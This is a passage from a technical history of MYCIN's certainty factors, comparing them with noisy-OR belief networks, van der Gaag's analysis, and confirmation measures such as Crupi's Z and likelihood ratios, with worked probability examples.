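They also argued that a network usually takes less work than rules that represent the same dependencies. This is true of the exact sets of rules they had constructed, which needed a rule for every combination of findings. But MYCIN's builders had never attempted such a set. They were choosing between a set of rules that gave approximate answers and a network that required more work.

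One remedy, credited in the footnote to Kim and Pearl, is to calculate the large table from a few simpler probabilities. In the alarm's table, a burglary alone fails to set off the alarm 5% of the time, and an earthquake alone fails 80% of the time. If the two fail independently, both fail 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the time, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.96 when both occur, which matches Heckerman's table.

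The general form is the noisy-OR model. Each cause k that is present produces the effect with probability qₖ, independently of the others, and the effect occurs if at least one of them succeeds. A "leak" probability q₀ covers causes that the network does not mention. Then

P(no effect | the causes present) = (1 − q₀) × the product of (1 − qₖ) over those causes

With 20 causes, the expert supplies 21 numbers instead of a million.

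In their 1993 paper *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, Heckerman and Shwe (2013) tested this model on QMR-DT, a network of 600 diseases, 4,000 findings and 40,000 links between them. The network came from the knowledge base of Quick Medical Reference, the successor to INTERNIST-1. They compared the model with naive Bayes and with a model that considers each disease separately and multiplies the likelihood ratios for its presence versus its absence. This last model is mathematically equivalent to MYCIN's merging function. All three models used the same underlying probabilities, so their answers differed only because of their assumptions.

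An example shows what goes wrong when diseases do not compete. Suppose that 10% of patients have flu and 20% have a cold, independently of each other. Flu causes fever with probability 0.8, and a cold causes it with probability 0.3. A second symptom has the same probabilities, and neither symptom has any other cause. The calculations for a patient with both symptoms are as follows.

| Disease | Before the symptoms | Noisy-OR network | Each disease separately |
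|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cold | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The network takes into account that flu already explains the symptoms. The separate calculation counts both symptoms fully as evidence for the cold and also for flu.

The same error was much larger in the test. Heckerman and Shwe used 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine* in which pathologists had established the diagnosis at autopsy. For the first patient, who had four disorders, the noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5, while the model equivalent to MYCIN's function gave 43 of the top 50 a probability that high. Naive Bayes, which allows only one disease at a time, gave none of them a probability above 0.5. Heckerman and Shwe had expected errors in these directions, but their size surprised them.

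The noisy-OR answers agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three of the 20 cases the correct diagnosis ranked 74th, 116th and 212th. Naive Bayes agreed better with the autopsy in some patients with a single disease. Heckerman and Shwe added that an autopsy establishes what the patient had, which may differ from what the available findings made most probable.

The better answers took much longer to compute. One exact method was efficient for up to 15 findings that were present, but these patients had 18 to 51. Heckerman and Shwe knew of no exact method fast enough for such cases, so they estimated the probabilities by drawing 70,000 to 100,000 random samples per case. This took up to three hours on a Macintosh Quadra 950, while each of the other two models took less than a second. A program like MYCIN, which had to recommend a drug before the laboratory results came back, could have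 tolerated some delay, but a physician could hardly have consulted it at that speed.

### Shortliffe and the move to belief networks

By 1992 Shortliffe, one of the inventors of certainty factors, was arguing for belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman described both theoretical and practical limitations of the certainty-factor model. Acknowledging the practical limitations was the greater concession, because Shortliffe and Buchanan had defended the model on practical grounds.

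Heckerman and Shortliffe now called belief networks "a promising approach to the practical construction of expert systems". They described a belief network as similar to the certainty factor model but firmly grounded in probability theory. Both methods represent knowledge as a graph of separate links and pass the effects of evidence along them. They claimed only that networks overcome many of the older model's limitations.

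This was less of a reversal than it may seem, since the two inventors had treated probability theory as the ideal from the start. The choice of probabilistic methods had changed. An expert could now state only the dependencies that seemed important, instead of filling in a full table of joint probabilities or accepting the independence assumptions of naive Bayes.

### MYCIN's formula and the noisy-OR model

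*The Certainty Factor Model*, from the early 1990s, still described certainty factors as the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. A decade later, Lucas (2001) reported in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks* that researchers and developers had stopped looking at the model and that many considered it of only historical interest. Lucas thought they underestimated the model, because two popular ways of filling in a belief network's probability tables, noisy-OR and noisy-AND, "appear to be reinventions" of MYCIN's combining functions.

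The algebra for noisy-OR is short. Let one cause produce an effect with probability a and another produce it with probability b. If there is no leak and the causes act independently, both fail with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so

P(effect | both causes) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b × (1 − a)

This is MYCIN's function for merging two favourable rules.

*Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides from Radboud University that draws on Lucas's paper, extends the comparison to chains. One rule leads from flu to fever with strength 0.8, and another from a cold to fever with strength 0.3. The patient certainly has a cold, and flu has a certainty of 0.6. MYCIN's rule for chains gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the first rule, and the merging function combines this with the second rule to give 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.636. *Redeneren met onzekerheid II*, a Dutch set of slides from the same university,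 shows the corresponding belief network, in which flu has a probability of 0.6 and fever has a probability of exactly 0.636.

The chain agrees only because the example assumes that the flu rule contributes nothing when the patient does not have flu. In general,

P(h|report) = P(h|e) × P(e|report) + P(h|not-e) × P(not-e|report)

and MYCIN's product is only the first term. If patients without flu had a 10% chance of fever from some other cause, the second term would add 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the result for that part of the network would be 0.52 instead of 0.48.

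The formulas match, but a and b mean different things in them. In a noisy-OR model, a is the probability that a cause produces an effect, whereas in MYCIN it is how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. MYCIN's rules usually led from effects, such as a stain, to the organism that caused them. The close agreement in the lecture example comes from reversing the rules, so that they lead from diseases to fever.

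The difference affects how one reads the result. If a and b are both 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 in either case. For noisy-OR, 0.75 is the probability that the effect occurs. For MYCIN's function, under the likelihood-ratio reading, it means that the evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 4, which raises a prior probability of 0.01 to about 0.04.

A network can also use its noisy-OR table in reverse, to infer causes from effects, whereas MYCIN could not reverse a rule. With the earlier figures for flu and colds, fever alone raises the probability of flu from 10% to 60%. If the physician then learns that the patient has a cold, the probability of flu falls to 24%, because the cold may account for the fever. In MYCIN, a rule from fever to flu would still apply at full strength. The system would need a separate rule treating a cold as evidence against flu, with the same difficulties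 as the rule treating an earthquake as evidence against a burglary.

The match with noisy-OR holds only when both certainty factors are positive, so van Melle's formula for conflicting evidence has no counterpart in an ordinary noisy-OR table. MYCIN's rule for conjunctions resembles noisy-AND less closely. If two necessary causes succeed independently with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, both succeed with probability 0.48, whereas MYCIN takes the minimum, 0.6.

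"Reinvention" also gives MYCIN slightly too much credit, because the formula is the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs, and Gordon and Shortliffe had traced it back to Bernoulli. Lucas observed that such structures are common in working belief networks, where an expert can give one number for each link and a formula combines them. MYCIN's builders had wanted the same convenience, and noisy-OR provides it under a more limited assumption, that several causes of one effect act independently.

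*Reasoning with Uncertainty* describes certainty factors as an early approach and belief networks and related graphical models as the state of the art, although it acknowledges that some rule-based systems are still useful. It also says that many methods of reasoning with uncertain rules correspond, at least in part, to particular network structures. Someone converting existing rules to a network could therefore check, for each group of rules with the same conclusion, whether the premises are causes or symptoms of that conclusion. If they are separate causes, a noisy-OR table can use the merging formula unchanged, with the strengths reassessed as probabilities. If they are symptoms, as in most of MYCIN's rules, the arcs have to run from the conclusion to the premises, and the expert has to supply different numbers.

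## Later arguments over the original definition, 1988 to the present

Belief networks reused MYCIN's merging formula with different inputs. Debate also continued over the 1975 definition, which made a certainty factor the proportion of disbelief or belief that evidence removes. In 1988 van der Gaag worked out how much of MYCIN's arithmetic the definition supports, and in 1992 Dan and Dudeck disputed some of the criticism of it. Philosophers and psychologists then adopted the definition's formula as a general measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

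### Defined values and calculated values

Shortliffe and Buchanan wrote MB[h, e₁ and e₂] both for the value the definition assigns and for the value the program calculates. Van der Gaag thought this notation suggested properties that the measures do not have in general. The notation also used the same "and" for two findings in one rule and for two separate rules, as if both had to give the same result. But if one rule uses A and B together to support h with strength 0.7, the program returns 0.7, and if two separate rules, one using A and the other B, each support h with strength 0.5, it returns 0.75.

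In *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems*, van der Gaag (1989) reformulates the model, adding a third item to each certainty factor, the chain of rules that led to the hypothesis. Her 1988 analysis had already used this notation to distinguish the measures that follow from the probabilities, the totals of MB and MD that a program calculates from its rules, and the single certainty factors that EMYCIN calculated without keeping those totals. She then asked whether each combining function gives the defined value when its inputs are exact.

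| Step | Does it agree with the 1975 definition? |
|---|---|
| Merging two favourable findings | Yes, if they are independent in the whole population and given not-h |
| Merging two unfavourable findings | Yes, if they are independent in the whole population and given h |
| Merging a favourable and an unfavourable finding | No |
| Passing a factor along a chain | Yes, if every case of h is a case of the intermediate conclusion, and every case of that shows the evidence |
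| Taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" | No, and no natural conditions would make it agree |

(Her closing summary gives the first two conditions the wrong way round. The proofs require them as they stand in the table.)

The third row fails because, under the definition, the findings taken together either raise the probability of h or lower it, so either MB or MD must be 0. After conflicting findings, MYCIN's totals for MB and MD are both positive. Later evidence can only increase them, so the error stays unless one total reaches 1 and the program sets the other to 0.

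Van der Gaag also concluded that EMYCIN lost nothing by working with single certainty factors, because they always match the factors that separate totals of MB and MD would give. This is true for merging rules, in any order and with any amount of conflict, but not always for "and" and "or". Suppose one condition has an MB of 0.8 and an MD of 0.7, which gives a factor of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, and another has an MB of 0.5 and an MD of 0, which gives a factor of 0.5. With separate totals, "or" takes the larger MB, 0.8, and the smaller MD, 0, which gives a factor of 0.8. EMYCIN takes the larger factor, 0.5. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes exact inputs, for which MB or MD is always 0.

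The analysis treats each step separately. It does not cover how errors build up over a consultation, how large the errors are when the conditions fail, or whether medical findings ever meet the conditions.

Later in 1988, van der Gaag compared certainty factors with PROSPECTOR's method in *Different Notions of Uncertainty in Quasi-Probabilistic Models*. She wrote that builders of expert systems still often used both because no sound method was yet fast enough. She argued that the two express different notions of uncertainty. In the earlier example of the uncertain laboratory report, PROSPECTOR's 0.536 for *Streptococcus* is a probability and MYCIN's 0.42 is a change in belief, so both were right.

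### Dan and Dudeck's objections

Dan and Dudeck argued that the problems Adams had found in the 1975 formula would affect any probabilistic definition of this kind. They found similar problems in Heckerman's interpretation, which makes the certainty factor a function of the likelihood ratio.

They seem to be right about rankings. Suppose the evidence leaves one hypothesis at a probability of 0.6 and raises another from 0.1 to 0.2. Every measure of change gives the first hypothesis 0 and the second a positive number, and so ranks the less probable hypothesis higher. Independence is also a problem for both definitions. Heckerman's reading drops the assumption that findings are independent in the whole population, but it still needs them to be independent given not-h. With three or more competing hypotheses, Johnson's theorem then allows at most one relevant finding for each. The likelihood-ratio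 reading handles conflicting findings correctly under its own assumptions, but the 1975 definition does not.

Dan and Dudeck also rejected one of Heckerman's arguments against the original definition. The step most open to challenge is in his example about the order of the evidence, in which a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, one finding supports it with strength 0.7, and another opposes it with strength 0.5. Heckerman obtained a final probability of 0.41 in one order and 0.76 in the other, and concluded that the definition makes belief depend on the order.

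The calculation uses certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5 in both orders, but the definition doesn't imply that a finding keeps its factor once the probability has changed. If the findings are conditionally independent given h and given not-h, their likelihood ratios are 6.83 and 0.375, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Order | After the first finding | After both | Factor of the second finding |
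|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting finding first | 0.82 | 0.63 | −0.23 |
| Opposing finding first | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Both orders end at a probability of 0.63, as they must. The opposing finding has a factor of −0.5 if it comes first and −0.23 if it comes second, and the supporting finding's factor is likewise 0.7 or 0.54. The example shows that the definition and Heckerman's modularity axiom cannot both hold, so the contradiction comes from adding the axiom to the definition.

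As an objection to MYCIN the argument survives, since the program had one number per rule and used it whatever else was known. As an objection to the formula as a measure of a single change in belief, it fails. (MYCIN's 1977 function gives 0.4 for this pair, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64 and is almost exactly right. That is luck. For the conflicting findings in the invented hospital, the same function gave −0.6 where the answer was 0.)

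A later proposal drops the direct probabilistic reading and has the program store belief and belief update as two separate numbers. For Mr. Holmes's alarm, it would record that the two calls are strong evidence and also that the alarm probably did not sound. This solves the ranking problem, because the program can rank hypotheses by belief and use the updates only to combine evidence. It does not save much work, though, because each hypothesis needs a starting belief, which is in effect a prior, and the program needs a rule for applying an update to a belief. If that rule meets Heckerman's axioms, updates are modular, and findings are conditionally independent, the update is again a form of the likelihood ratio.

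### The same formula in confirmation theory

Philosophers who study confirmation had meanwhile proposed many ways to measure how far evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, list eight, no two of which always rank pieces of evidence in the same order. They then defend a ninth, which they call Z:

Z(e,h) = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if e raises the probability of h

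Z(e,h) = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / P(h) if e lowers it

This is the 1975 certainty factor. They do not mention MYCIN. The only forerunner they found was the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who graphed the same quantity in 1958 but preferred to multiply it by P(e).

They arrive at Z by treating confirmation as an extension of deductive logic. Proof of a hypothesis should then always score higher than inconclusive evidence, and refutation should always score lower. The difference P(h|e) − P(h) fails this test. Learning that a die shows a 2 proves that it does not show a 1, and raises the probability of that hypothesis from 5/6 to 1, a difference of 1/6. Learning only that the die shows a 1 or a 2 raises the probability of a 1 from 1/6 to 1/2, a difference of 1/3, so the inconclusive evidence scores twice as high as the proof. Z gives 1 for the proof and 0.4 for the inconclusive evidence.

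Seven of the eight measures fail in some way like this. Dividing each by the highest value it could reach for that hypothesis and evidence, or by the absolute value of the lowest if the evidence is unfavourable, repairs it. For example, the difference P(h|e) − P(h) can be at most 1 − P(h), and the ratio P(h|e)/P(h), less 1, can be at most (1 − P(h))/P(h). Dividing each by its limit gives the first line of Z in both cases. The other five measures also turn into Z.

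The eighth measure, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952, needs no repair. In terms of the likelihood ratio L, it is (L − 1)/(L + 1). Duda noticed this measure in 1975, and Heckerman preferred it to the original definition. Confirmation theorists are therefore choosing between the same two formulas as artificial intelligence researchers did earlier, although the two groups had largely different reasons for their choices.

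### The symmetry argument

Crupi and his co-authors choose between the two with a second principle. When a swap or a negation turns one argument into another, a measure should rate the two as equally strong exactly where logic treats them alike. Their examples use playing cards, where jacks are face cards and aces are not.

| Change to the argument | Favourable evidence | Unfavourable evidence |
|---|---|---|
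| Negate the hypothesis | Equal and opposite: a jack proves "face card" and refutes "not a face card" | Equal and opposite: an ace refutes "face card" and proves "not a face card" |
| Swap evidence and hypothesis | Different: a jack proves "face card", but a face card does not prove "jack" | Equal: an ace refutes "face card", and a face card refutes "ace" |
| Negate the evidence | Different: a jack proves "face card", but "not a jack" does not refute it | Different: an ace refutes "face card", but "not an ace" does not prove it |

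The requirements for four further combinations of these changes follow from the first two rows, and Z meets them all. When evidence is unfavourable, Z equals P(h|e)/P(h) − 1, which by Bayes' theorem equals P(e|h)/P(e) − 1, so swapping e and h makes no difference. Duda's measure fails the swap requirement for unfavourable evidence unless h and e have the same prior probability.

When the evidence about the card is conclusive, both measures give −1 in both directions, so they disagree only when it is inconclusive. Crupi and colleagues imagine three devices that inspect a card with 95% accuracy. One reports whether it is a jack, one whether it is an ace, and one whether it is a face card. In the next table, the devices' errors are assumed to be independent.

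| Evidence and hypothesis | Z | Duda's measure |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack" reported, for a report of "face card" | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| "Face card" reported, for a report of "jack" | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| "Ace" reported, for a report of "face card" | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| "Face card" reported, for a report of "ace" | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Crupi and his co-authors see no reason why the last two arguments should differ in strength, since the two reports are almost incompatible. That intuition is reasonable, but the objection to Duda's measure depends heavily on it, because the gap in question is only 0.04. Someone who cares more about another property, such as whether the measure changes with the prior, could accept that gap.

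The principle also allows more than one scale, since raising the absolute value of Z to any positive power and keeping Z's sign gives another measure that passes every test. Heckerman's axioms had similarly allowed more than one function of the likelihood ratio.

### Judgements about urns

Crupi and his co-authors also compared the measures with human judgement, using data from an earlier experiment. One urn contained 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and the other 15 black and 25 white. For each of 26 participants, the experimenters secretly chose an urn at random and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how strongly the result counted for or against each urn. For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ten judgements and the predicted values of each measure, based on the contents of the urns and the previous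 draws. The table gives the average correlations for some of the measures.

| Predictor | Correlation, first urn | Correlation, second urn |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Duda's measure | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| P(e\|h) − P(e\|not-h) | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| P(h\|e) − P(h) | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Z did best, but its lead over Duda's measure was tiny. The difference was not statistically significant for the first urn and barely reached the usual threshold for the second. Z was the better predictor for 18 of the 26 people.

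The design limited how much the two measures could differ. They are equal when the prior is one half, so they give the same prediction for the first draw, 0.33 for the first urn if the ball is black. They differ once the probability moves away from one half. After one black ball, the first urn has a probability of 2/3. A second black ball then scores 0.42 by Z and 0.35 by Duda's measure, while a white ball instead scores −0.33 by Z and −0.43 by Duda's measure.

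The last row of the results may matter more for MYCIN, because the participants' answers followed the change in probability much more closely than the probability itself. People can therefore tell the two apart when asked about the effect of the evidence. A clearer question than MYCIN's "how much certainty?" might have produced numbers closer to the 1975 definition, though it is far easier to judge evidence from balls drawn from a known urn than evidence for meningitis.

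### Objections to Z

In *Medidas de apoyo evidencial*, Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza (2010) argue that the support that evidence gives a hypothesis should not depend on its prior probability. They consider dependence on the prior the central disagreement between the rival measures. Z does badly by their standard, since the three *Streptococcus* findings score 0.70 in the invented hospital but only 0.10 in the one where the organism is rarer.

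Iranzo and Martínez de Lejarza prefer the measure P(h|e) − P(h|not-e), usually called S. The prior does not appear in this expression, but S still changes if the organism becomes rarer and the test stays the same. In the two hospitals, S is 0.75 and 0.11, while the likelihood ratio is 12.7 in both. Anyone who wants a property of the test alone therefore has more reason to choose the likelihood ratio.

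Every measure in the debate is a function of the probabilities of e and h and their combinations, which is open to objection as a description of how people judge. *Determinants of confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, 2007) showed experimentally that people's judgements sometimes depend on other things as well. A formula might still have worked within any one subject area, but *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, by the same three researchers, reports evidence against this weaker claim too. A second-order probability expresses uncertainty about a probability. For example, a ball from an urn known to be half black and a ball from an urn of unknown composition may both be black with probability 1/2, but the second figure is much less certain. Two of the three researchers had also defended Z, but they evidently did not regard it as a complete account of human judgement.

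Crupi, Chater and Tentori did not treat the original measure as the only one worth having. Their paper *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures* gave new foundations to two of its rivals, the probability ratio and likelihood ratio measures. Critics had complained that earlier derivations of these measures relied on mathematical assumptions that were too demanding or poorly motivated, and the new theorems avoid those assumptions. Heckerman's derivation, which required smooth functions, was of the older type.

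More recent work has often returned to the likelihood ratio. Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues, again including Tentori, used a version compressed into a limited range to model how people judge the impact of evidence (2021). In one of their examples, a figure is black with probability 0.33 and white with probability 0.67. Learning that it is a circle raises the probability of black to 0.5, so the evidence supports black even though white is equally probable. In *The Bayes' factor*, Bozza (2021) argues that the likelihood ratio is the best measure of evidence in court and that alternatives in legal and forensic use fail necessary logical conditions. The ratio also has a practical use in court, because a forensic scientist can report how much more probable a trace is if the suspect left it than if someone else did, without taking a view on the suspect's guilt.

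### One step and several steps

Crupi and his co-authors defend the formula that Adams and Heckerman criticised, but they use it for a different purpose, which is to measure how strongly one piece of evidence, e, supports one hypothesis, h, given what is already known. They mention that confirmation depends on background knowledge as well as on e and h, but they leave background knowledge out of their notation for simplicity. In the urn experiment they accounted for it by recalculating the probabilities after every draw, whereas MYCIN's program left it out.

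For favourable evidence, that omission is the whole problem. Suppose that Z₁ measures the first step, from the prior to the probability after e₁, and Z₂ measures the second step from there. Each is the fraction of the remaining disbelief that the step removes, so for the two together

1 − Z = (1 − Z₁) × (1 − Z₂)

This is MYCIN's merging function, and it is exact without assuming independence. The two favourable findings in the hospital raise the probability of *Streptococcus* from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.9. The first step scores 0.5. The second scores 0.75, because the probability rises by 0.3 out of a possible 0.4. Together they give 0.875, the correct value. MYCIN's combined value was 0.75 because it used 0.5 for both steps, as if the second finding had also raised the probability from 0.2 instead of from 0.6.

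When evidence conflicts, even measuring afresh at every step is not enough. An example is a favourable step with a score of 0.5 followed by an unfavourable one with a score of −2/3.

| Prior | After the favourable step | After the unfavourable step | Z for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

The two scores are the same in every row but the correct total differs, so no function of the scores alone can give all three totals. A program also needs the prior. MYCIN's 1977 function returns −0.33, which is correct only when the prior is one third.

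Likelihood ratios do not have this difficulty, because updating any prior by ratios of 6 and 1/6 returns it to its original value. When findings are conditionally independent, likelihood ratios are modular updates in Horvitz and Heckerman's sense, but Z is not.

No single measure both combines in this way and satisfies the symmetry principle. Heckerman argued that any update that meets his axioms, with conditionally independent findings, is an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. Such an update therefore ranks evidence in the same order as Duda's measure, and Crupi and his co-authors proved that every measure with that ranking violates their principle. Z is a reasonable choice for judging a single argument, but a program that stores a number for each rule and merges them later needs the likelihood ratio.

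### The 1977 function as a uninorm

In 1998, Tsadiras and Margaritis showed that van Melle's 1977 function is a uninorm when certainty factors are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. De Baets and Fodor gave another proof in 1999. A uninorm is an operation on numbers from 0 to 1 that gives the same result in any order and any grouping, never falls when one of its inputs rises, and has a neutral value that leaves other numbers unchanged. The neutral value can be anywhere in the range. Multiplication is a uninorm with neutral value 1, a + b − ab is one with neutral value 0, and van Melle's rescaled function has neutral value 1/2. It behaves like a rescaled multiplication when both inputs are below 1/2, and like a rescaled a + b − ab when both are above 1/2.

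The 1977 function is a representable uninorm, which means it becomes ordinary addition after a change of scale. A positive factor X becomes −ln(1 − X), and a negative one becomes ln(1 + X). For example, 0.6 and −0.5 become 0.916 and −0.693, which add up to 0.223. This converts back to 0.2, the same result as van Melle's formula gives. PROSPECTOR's way of combining evidence, in the form Duda gave it, is also a representable uninorm, but with a different scale. The 1975 function is not one if a program keeps only one running number, because the order of the rules then affects the result.

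Most of this was already in Hájek's result that certainty factors strictly between −1 and 1 form an ordered group. The newer work adds the end points, which lie outside the group, and connects MYCIN with operations that fuzzy logic researchers had studied for other purposes. The connection does not give certainty factors a probabilistic meaning, because the class is defined without reference to probability.

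No value for the combination of 1 and −1 would make the function continuous there, because a factor of 1 combined with anything above −1 gives 1, and a factor of −1 combined with anything below 1 gives −1. A uninorm must still assign a value, while MYCIN treated the case as an error. Near that point, small differences in the inputs have large effects. Factors of 0.99 and −0.99 cancel to 0, but 0.999 and −0.99 give 0.9. Raising a factor from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the corresponding likelihood ratio from 100 to 1,000.
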